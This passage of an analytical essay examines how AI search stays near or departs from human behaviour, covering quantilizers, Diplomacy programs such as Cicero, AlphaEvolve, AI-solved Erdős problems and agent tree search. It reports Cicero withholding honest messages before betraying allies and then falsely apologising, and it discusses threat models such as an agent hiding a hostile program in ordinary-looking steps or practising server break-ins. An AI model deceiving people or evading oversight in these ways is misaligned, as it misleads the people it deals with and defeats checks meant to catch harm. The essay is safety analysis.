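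Yudkowsky is more persuasive than Christiano on the comparison itself. Retraining moved AlphaGo Zero's base distribution toward strong play because the rules of Go determined who won each game. The same loop with a flawed scorer of plans would move the base distribution toward whatever the scorer overrates, and each round would start from proposals that the last round had distorted. The objection shows that AlphaGo's success is weak evidence that amplification would keep improving. It doesn't show that amplification would become dangerous, because Christiano's proposal avoids maximising a score of this kind.

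The two also disagreed about how close an imitation has to be. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but he doubted that an imitation with small errors would be. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while secretly sending phone signals through the computer's memory. Checking that such a program solves the cube is easy, but checking that it does nothing else is hard. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and planned to have a smarter overseer look for hidden side effects, which he called a hard problem.

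### Quantilizers

The n-fold limit can also serve as a design rule. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how the agent ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score, takes the top fraction q, and picks at random from that fraction according to the base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser that takes the best action available.

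Taylor showed that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm of acting straight from the base distribution. The proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest until the probabilities sum to 1. Since the rest used to sum to q, scaling it up means dividing by q, so for every action

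Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

and the last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful. Suppose one human-like plan in a million causes a billion dollars of damage and the others cause none. The base distribution then costs $1,000 per plan on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $100,000. A maximiser could cost the full billion every time, if the damaging plan had the highest score.

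No method that guarantees the same bound for every possible kind of harm can score higher than the quantilizer. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, and that action were the only harmful one, the expected harm would exceed the bound. So the method can give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q, and it scores highest by giving that maximum to the highest-scoring actions, as the quantilizer does.

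One way to build a 0.01-quantilizer is to keep drawing until a draft reaches the top 1 percent, which takes 100 draws on average. Best-of-100 also makes no draft more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so the same bound on harm applies. But it raises the chance of a top 1 percent draft by less than the full factor of 100, because in about 37 percent of cases (0.99^100) none of its drafts is in the top 1 percent.

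Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee holds when the score can overrate an action by any amount but can underrate it only up to a limit. Without that limit, ordinary actions might look harmless on average only because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms, and the top-scoring fraction could contain the harms but miss the benefits. Carey proves that imitation is then the only strategy with a guarantee.

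Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple environments, each with a score that an agent could exploit. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, when the real aim was to travel, and the agent trained to maximise points leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than the maximisers in all three environments, but they did less well against plain imitation than the abstract suggests. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball, the only environment where the guarantee applied. Too little data may be part of the reason, since an eighth of the 380 recorded pinball games is fewer than 50.

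### Whether a safe quantilizer can be useful

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing adds little to the underlying language model, because it makes the model more powerful only by making it less safe. A model that imitates a good person and answers once is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare in the base distribution. Lowering q makes both more likely. The model might then write as a more capable biologist than any now alive, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

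Jermyn adds that the method is inefficient. Finding a plan in the top fraction q takes about 1/q draws and provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so 1,000 draws give about 10 bits and a million give only about 20. He suspects that a bigger model with more training would be a better use of the compute.

The trade-off gets worse as useful plans become rarer relative to harmful ones. Suppose a useful plan has a base probability of one in a million, a catastrophic plan has one in a trillion, and the scorer ranks both near the top. A quantilizer with q set to one in a million can often return the useful plan, and it returns the catastrophic one with probability at most one in a million. If the two plans were equally common, no choice of q would separate them. Jermyn's argument shows that the guarantee weakens as q falls, but actual harm may rise more slowly, because it reaches the bound only if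 the harmful plans are in the top fraction.

One commenter under Jermyn's post considers this statistical trade-off fairly unimportant and worries more that the base distribution isn't safe. Another points out that the guarantee fails if a single action can do unlimited harm. A third suggests feeding selected outputs back into the model so that what it represents as a good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn is not much reassured, because a gradual path could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous system.

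*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines the worry about the base distribution. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from a base policy. Ideally, the base policy would be the behaviour of someone they trust, but in practice they have only a learned imitation. The imitation has to give some probability to actions that, as far as it knows, the person might take, even if the person never would. Staying close to it therefore constrains the agent less than staying close to the person. The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action little probability unless it is confident that the person might take it. The paper states the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". However, the imitator may sometimes leave no acceptable action, so the agent has to ask a human for help.

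### Likely steps that form an unlikely plan

Quantilizers have a further problem when an agent acts over many steps. In the 20-step plan, each right step had an unremarkable probability of 1/10. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make each of them up to ten times as likely, and so the complete plan up to 10^20 times as likely. The bound on harm grows by the same factor, which makes it useless. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws all 20 steps as one plan can make that plan at most ten times as likely.

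Taylor gives an extreme example. A program buys or sells one share every minute. People do each about half the time, so the program can't make either choice more than twice as likely as it is for people. But another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The trades could spell out the code of a hostile AI. Each trade would look ordinary, but the full sequence would have a base probability of 2^−1,000,000.

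A plan can be very unlikely as a whole without being suspicious, just as any particular day in a person's life is a sequence of ordinary choices that nobody will ever repeat exactly. Checking one step at a time can't reveal what kind of plan the steps add up to, which is what matters. Quantilizing whole plans would restore the limit on how far the finished plan can stray from the base distribution, but an agent has to respond to events that it couldn't foresee when it drew the plan. Sampling complete plans also takes as many draws as best-of-n, which is 10^20 for a plan as rare as the one above. Stepwise selection avoids needing that many draws, but it removes the limit.

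## Chess, Go and Diplomacy programs kept close to human play

Staying near the base distribution lowers a quantilizer's score. In some games, though, a program scores higher by staying near human play, because the other players are people and a move's success depends on how they react. The best evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and from a search method that researchers led by Meta tested on chess, Go and Diplomacy.

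### A price for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, start from a network that imitates human players, which they call the *anchor policy*, τ. Their search looks for the policy π that maximises

expected value of π − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

The second term is the KL divergence of π from the anchor, and λ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. When λ is large, the penalty outweighs any gain in expected value, so the program plays like the imitation. When λ is close to zero, the program plays whatever has the highest expected value.

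If the value of each action is fixed, the best policy multiplies its human probability by exp(value/λ) and then rescales everything to sum to 1. Suppose people choose the usual action with probability 0.5 and a rare one with probability 0.0001, a ratio of 5,000. The program finds the two equally attractive when

exp(lead in value / λ) = 5,000
lead in value = 8.5 × λ

On a scale from 0 for a total loss to 1 for an outright win, the rare action needs a lead of 0.85 when λ is 0.1, and hardly any action has a lead that large. When λ is 0.001, it needs a lead of less than 0.01, so the human data affects the choice in little more than near-ties.

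AlphaGo's selection rule also biases the search toward human moves, but more weakly, and the bias fades as the number of simulations grows. Jacob and colleagues used the same rule for chess and Go, and varied the constant c to adjust the strength of the bias.

### Stronger and more human in chess and Go

A network that only imitates people often plays worse than they do. The chess networks in the experiment, called Maia, each learned from about 10 million online games between players in one rating band, and the Go network learned from about 73,000 professional games. The Maia network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, probably because people calculate ahead and the network doesn't.

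Jacob and colleagues gave each network a search of 50 simulations per move and counted how often its first choice matched the human's move in other games.

| Players imitated | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

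Search with a moderate pull toward human moves predicted those moves slightly better than imitation alone, but with a weak pull (c = 0.5) it predicted them worse. The gains are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 points. Search also made the programs much stronger, and some settings that improved prediction won more than 90 percent of games against the same network without search.

So an imitation network's probabilities are an imperfect record of human behaviour, and a little search can bring a program closer to what people do. But the search used only 50 simulations, and by the arithmetic for move 37, a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would normally not be simulated even once. These programs improved within the range of ordinary play, and the experiment did not test whether the best play is within that range.

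### When the other players are part of the environment

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

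In Diplomacy, the rules determine the new position once all seven players have revealed their orders, but a program has to predict what the other six will order.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human data. "No-press" means the players can't talk. A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders, so one network proposes candidates and another scores the positions that could follow. The search looks one turn ahead for an *equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

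DORA also made small random changes to orders that already looked good, which let it find good actions that its network would hardly ever propose. In one position, only two of Austria's actions would dislodge an important French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. Using these local changes in training raised DORA's rating by about 100 points, compared with about 30 for trying random orders.

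In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top players and had an average score of 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. Self-play suits such games because, when a two-player game is balanced and one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

The full game gave a different result. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that searches over human-like proposals, averaged 11 percent, below an equal share. One SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1 percent. DORA played well when most of the other players were copies of itself but badly among the more human-like SearchBots, although it averaged 22.8 percent against six copies of a weaker imitation program.

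DORA also did badly with a second DORA trained the same way from a different random start. One copy of either version among six of the other averaged between 3 and 8 percent. No human habits were involved, so human weakness can't explain the result. Two allies may do equally well whichever one attacks and whichever supports, but they have to expect the same arrangement. Each training run apparently produced its own conventions.

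This differs from Go, where AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and still matched professionals' moves about half the time. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted only 29.1 percent of human orders in Diplomacy, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the Diplomacy one counts orders to single units. A strong Go move is strong whatever the opponent expects, which gives separate learners a reason to arrive at similar play, whereas a support order in Diplomacy is useless if the ally attacks somewhere else.

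Two more recent papers report similar results. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) took networks trained to imitate people at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and trained them further. Without a penalty for leaving human play, the networks seemed to become incompatible with the imitation networks they had started from. In simulated driving, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found that programs trained with and without such a penalty completed the task about equally well. Only the penalised ones stayed near human driving, while the others kept moving away from it throughout training. A program can therefore complete the task well while driving in a way that people would find hard to predict.

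### Tournaments against people

Jacob and colleagues also applied their price on leaving human play to Diplomacy, in an algorithm called piKL-hedge. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5 percent better than a search without the penalty and also predicted people better. Both searches chose among at most 30 of the likeliest human-like actions for each player, so even the one without a penalty could not go far from human play. (*DipLLM* (2025), on fine-tuning a language model for Diplomacy, still treats piKL-hedge as a typical search method.)

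Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then combined the method with self-play in a program called Diplodocus, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. It predicts the other players' moves by assuming a range of λ values, which covers everyone from players who stick closely to convention to players who mostly pursue their own advantage. Two versions, Low and High, differ in how freely the least conventional players in training could depart from human play.

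The team compared four programs with people in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Each program played 50 games. The team also tested these and other programs against a fixed pool of programs.

| Program | Use of human data in training | Score in the pool | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
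| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Imitation stands in for the other six players | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and source of proposals | 20% | Not tested |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout | 29% | 26% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions put Diplodocus-High first, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The standard errors in games against people were 3 to 4 points, so Diplodocus's advantage over DORA is fairly secure, but its advantage over BRBot is not. The difference between Diplodocus and BRBot is clear in the pool results, where the standard errors were about 1 point. However, five of the pool's eight programs used the same kind of planning as Diplodocus, which may have made them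 unusually easy for Diplodocus to predict.

Three expert players also judged games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low very weak because it kept abandoning its position for "questionable adventures", while another praised it for moves that were stronger than a human's and that nobody would expect a human to make.

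Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. It combines a language model trained on human Diplomacy conversations with a planner based on piKL, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do, and it picks Cicero's orders. The language model then writes messages to fit the plan, and filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

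If a player promises to retreat, the imitation network gives a retreat a higher probability, but Cicero's planner also takes into account whether that player would gain by breaking the promise. In one example, the planner kept Cicero's armies on the coast because an offered truce would have left Cicero too exposed.

Cicero played 40 anonymous seven-player games against 82 people in an online league. It averaged 25.8 percent of the total score, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent each, and it ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. These results show that a program kept near human play can do very well. They don't show how much the human anchor helped, because the team reports no league games by a version without it.

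### Whether a better model of people would remove the penalty

DORA may have done badly only because it predicted people badly. A program that knew exactly how the other players would respond could rank every action by its real consequences, and restricting it to human-like actions could never raise its score. An experiment with the two-player version of DORA gives an idea of how much an exact model helps. Bakhtin and colleagues froze the program and trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent won about 86 percent of games, even against a version with extra search, although DORA had beaten top human players.

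A person can't play millions of training games without changing how they play, so BRBot trained against an approximate model of people. Its six opponents were copies of the imitation network, and it looked for the best response to them without any penalty for unusual play. It did much better than DORA against people, but apparently not as well as Diplodocus. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the imitation network makes bad mistakes more often than people do, and a program that trains only against it learns to rely on those mistakes. One expert noticed that BRBot signalled friendship to every other player at once, which was "equivalent to not indicating anything at all".

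Diplodocus supports the reply more than its human anchor might suggest. After the opening turn, it chooses its own actions with a λ of only 0.0001. By the earlier calculation, an action that people choose once in 10,000 times then needs a lead of less than a tenth of a percentage point over the usual one. Cicero uses a λ of 0.003 for its own orders, so the same action would need a lead of about 2.6 points. Like Diplodocus, it applies a weaker penalty to its own choices than to its predictions of others. Both programs use human data mainly to predict people and to judge where a position will lead, and are then fairly free to depart from human play. Diplodocus is still limited mainly by having to pick from 30 candidates, which come from a network whose training kept it close to human play.

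Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus often used that freedom to play Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets. This left its border with France weak, but most French players did not attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. In one game, Diplodocus gave up all of England, its home territory, and later recovered to a very strong position. Zijlstra has adopted some of its ideas. He suspects the full German opening would raise his average result, but he still avoids it because it could ruin games in which he would otherwise do well.

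Even with a better model of people, some strange plans would still fail. If people meet an odd opening with suspicion, an accurate model predicts that suspicion, and the program chooses something more familiar because it scores better. Strange plans therefore remain at a disadvantage for as long as people react that way, even if the explicit penalty is removed. Human responses to strange plans are also the hardest to predict accurately, because records of human play contain few responses to moves that people rarely make.

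So when a plan depends on other people's cooperation, the best options may lie closer to the base distribution than they do in Go. The same argument gives much less reason to expect ordinary behaviour when a plan only needs people to overlook it. The German fleets succeeded because the French players misread them, and a program with a better model of people would be better at finding such openings.

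Staying close to human behaviour doesn't ensure honesty either. Zijlstra says that when Cicero was about to betray an ally, it would write several messages that were honest about its plan, but the filter would reject them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position, so the ally received nothing. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time, presumably because people in the training data often said this after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it twice on the same player.

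## Language models searching for proofs and programs

Language models come closest to AlphaGo's situation in mathematics and programming. Unlike Cicero, a model searching for a proof or program doesn't have to anticipate how people will react, because their opinions don't affect whether its answer is correct. The model proposes an answer, a computer checks it exactly, and the two can repeat this thousands of times without affecting anything outside the computer.

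### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for computer programs. Its forerunner was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024). FunSearch evolved short functions. One of them built a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2 and no three points on a line. The previous record was 496 points.

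A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores the result. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

1. Draw earlier programs from a database, along with a prompt.
2. Have a language model write modified versions.
3. Compile the new programs and run the evaluator on them.
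4. Rank them, and add only the best correct ones to the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the model mostly works from programs that already score well, so small improvements accumulate from round to round. Like any stepwise selection, this could discard a change that would raise the score only after further changes. AlphaEvolve reduces that risk by keeping varied programs in its database. It can evolve several populations separately, or keep good programs of different lengths, so a program with a middling score may survive because it differs from the others.

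### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, because the answer has 16 entries and each is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 2×2 matrices need seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

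Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call 48 multiplications the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. The phrase "in this setting" excludes three earlier methods that use 48 or fewer. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968 that takes 48, and Abraham Waksman published one in 1970 that takes 46. Both rely on ab being equal to ba, which holds for numbers but not, in general, for matrix blocks, so unlike Strassen's method they can't be used to multiply larger matrices block by block. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind program, found a method that avoids this restriction and takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

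A method of this kind forms 48 products. Each multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and every entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. Let i, j and k number the 16 entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and the answer, and let u, v and w be the weights that product r uses for them. The method is correct if, for every combination of i, j and k,

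Σ u_r(i) · v_r(j) · w_r(k) = T(i,j,k), summed over the 48 products

where T is 1 if the schoolbook formula for entry k includes entry i times entry j, and 0 otherwise. That gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a laptop can check in well under a second.

AlphaEvolve modified a program that searches for the weights, rather than writing the weights itself. The starting program used a standard numerical technique that adjusts the weights little by little to shrink the errors in these equations. In 15 modifications, AlphaEvolve changed how the program sets the initial weights, measures error and makes adjustments. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so a solution that was only approximately right would fail.

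Numerical optimisation therefore contributed to the discovery, and Novikov and colleagues give no probability for the final program comparable to the 1 in 10,000 for move 37. But a model would be very unlikely to write all 15 modifications in one draft, and anyone can check the improvement from 49 multiplications to 48. This makes the method a clearer case of tail discovery than move 37, whose value later Go programs have put in doubt. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic have since found a version that needs no complex numbers.

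### Sixty-eight open problems

AlphaEvolve needs a result that a program can score, but most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement. A program can also check proofs if they are written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used Lean to test models on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved problems for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

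The models had no internet access, but they could consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline and test their work in Lean as they went. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) guarded against cheating, such as redefining a term so that the problem becomes trivial or adding the conclusion as an axiom. Their checker compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof in a separate container.

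Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and Astra solved three more problems. The table covers all attempts, including the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
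| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so the larger budgets mattered, not just the repeated attempts. Astra had disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the result because the attempt had gone over budget.

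Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, between two and five on each, and solved none. If its average chance of success had been 2 percent per attempt, there would have been about a 3 percent chance of all 172 failing. A few more attempts on each problem would probably not have solved many of them.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two have this property, and their largest member is 2^(n−1). Erdős asked whether the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best construction people had found, the largest member was 0.22 × 2^n. Astra proved that the answer is no, because for suitable n the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n. Its answer to problem 74 also contradicted what Erdős and his co-authors had suspected. Its six disproofs contain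 three distinct arguments.

No solution to any of the 68 problems was known when Bloom chose them, so Astra can't have copied one. The solutions aren't necessarily alien, though, because a proof can be rare as a whole and still consist of steps that any mathematician would recognise. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

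### OpenAI's October manuscripts

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a release OpenAI made on 6 October. At least five of the newly solved problems must be among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve, which suggests that a better source of proposals can help more than more samples from the old one.

The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from a model that OpenAI has not made public. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent.

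About 42 percent of the main results, roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. The logic of these proofs is about as certain as any in mathematics, but someone still has to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had done this yet.

The other 216 or so rest on ordinary written proofs, which a reader has to check by following the argument. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also repaired 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute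 of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs not checked in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

In September OpenAI had also published the same model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean's check establishes only the formal statement, so the accompanying paper remains unverified.

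Lean also cannot check whether an idea is new. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that nearly all the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Much of the search therefore probably took place within the model's reasoning rather than in an outside loop like AlphaEvolve's.

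### Whether training finds new solutions

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers, lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning:

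| Model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.8% | about 50% |
| After training | 28.1% | 42.8% |

The trained model did better than the untrained one with one attempt but worse with many. The same reversal appeared in mathematics. On the Minerva benchmark, the untrained version of a larger model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one comparison on 30 competition problems from 2024, the untrained model solved every problem the trained model solved and four more.

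Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Training raises A to 90 percent but lowers B to 0.01 percent, because the model now nearly always uses the approach that works on A. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 10.5 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model solves both more than nine times in ten, while the trained model usually solves only A. AlphaGo showed a similar trade-off, since its search worked better with proposals from the policy trained to imitate human players than with those from the stronger but narrower self-play policy.

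Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that many of the untrained model's successes are lucky. The answers to the competition problems are whole numbers below 1,000, so faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right one. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, as judged by another language model, the trained model stayed ahead on those competitions even at large k. This is a good objection to the mathematics results, although Yue and colleagues had read some of the untrained model's solutions and found valid reasoning on hard problems. The objection is much weaker for the programming results, because a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

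In other replies, researchers question how far the finding generalises. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a wide range of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than was usual. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original model had failed no matter how many times it was sampled. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had been weakest. On some tasks where it was already strong, the team saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe.

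The strongest counterexample is *DELTA-Code*, in which Sun and colleagues (2025) built families of programming problems that a model failed to solve in 128 attempts. Since there were no complete solutions to reward, they first gave the model partial credit for passing some of the tests, then rewarded only complete solutions. After a long stretch with almost no success, the model's accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

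The original model gives every possible text some probability, so 128 failed attempts can't show that it lacked a solution. This makes it hard to tell a new solution from a very rare one by experiment. The difference hardly matters for the inference from Go, since training that turns a one-in-a-billion solution into the usual one has, in practice, found it. Yue and colleagues seem to be right about the training runs they studied, but the later experiments make it hard to argue that training on checkable rewards can never go further.

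### Why a plan for the world has no such check

Tail discovery carries over from Go to language models when results can be checked exactly and with little compute. AlphaEvolve's matrix method and Astra's disproof of problem 1 are both rare results that improve on what people had.

Even in mathematics, a check that is easy to run can take a lot of work to set up. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't stated and finding scores that guided the system toward valid solutions.

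Everything that determines whether a formal proof is valid is already in the file, but whether a plan for the world works depends partly on decisions that people haven't made yet, and no amount of preparation can supply those. Suppose a chain of bakeries wants to double its profits in three years, and an agent proposes halving the price of bread and charging for membership. A program can check that the budget adds up, but not how many customers will join or whether the supermarket next door will match the price. Someone could formally prove that the plan works if 30 percent of customers join, but the proof wouldn't show whether that many will.

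The bakery chain could test the plan by carrying it out, but that would take three years and give one result, which would also depend on the price of flour and the state of the economy. By then its customers and competitors would have changed, so it couldn't try the second plan on the list from the same starting point.

Small trials help where the effects are quick, measurable and reversible. The chain could test membership in one shop for a month, as online retailers test versions of a web page on a fraction of their visitors. But a trial in one shop won't show how a rival would respond if the whole chain offered membership. Political plans are often even harder to test. A party that hopes to win an election by splitting its opponents can't try this in one town without warning them, and the election happens only once.

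An agent can still adopt an extreme plan by ranking plans by its own forecasts and carrying out the top one, but it has much less assurance than AlphaEvolve that its choice is good. Some steps within a plan can be checked exactly and easily. For example, an agent that wants to break into a server can practise on a copy of the software, where each attempt either gets in or doesn't. Search could find rare and effective methods for steps like that, but the plan that connects them would still depend on guesses about what people will do.

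## Language-model agents searching websites and computer desktops

When a language model searches for a proof, adding a step changes only the text, so the result doesn't have to be predicted. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tree search over a model's reasoning this way. An agent that clicks, types and sends messages also changes things outside its text, such as a shopping basket or somebody's inbox, and it usually learns what an action does only by taking it.

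AlphaGo could examine tens of thousands of continuations before it placed a stone, because the rules determined where each one led. Websites have no such rules, so researchers have tried three substitutes. The agent can take an action and then go back, try the action on a copy of the computer, or ask a language model to predict the result.

### Trying an action and going back

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built what they believe was the first tree search to help agents on realistic websites. The sites were working copies of shops, forums and similar services, which the researchers ran themselves. The agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the search worked as follows:

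1. Take the most promising page found so far.
2. Ask GPT-4o 20 times whether the page completes the task (1 point), is on the way to completing it (0.5) or is a failure (0), and average the answers.
3. Ask GPT-4o 20 times for the next action, and add the pages that the five most common actions lead to.
4. After 20 pages, or once a page scores high enough, continue from the best page.

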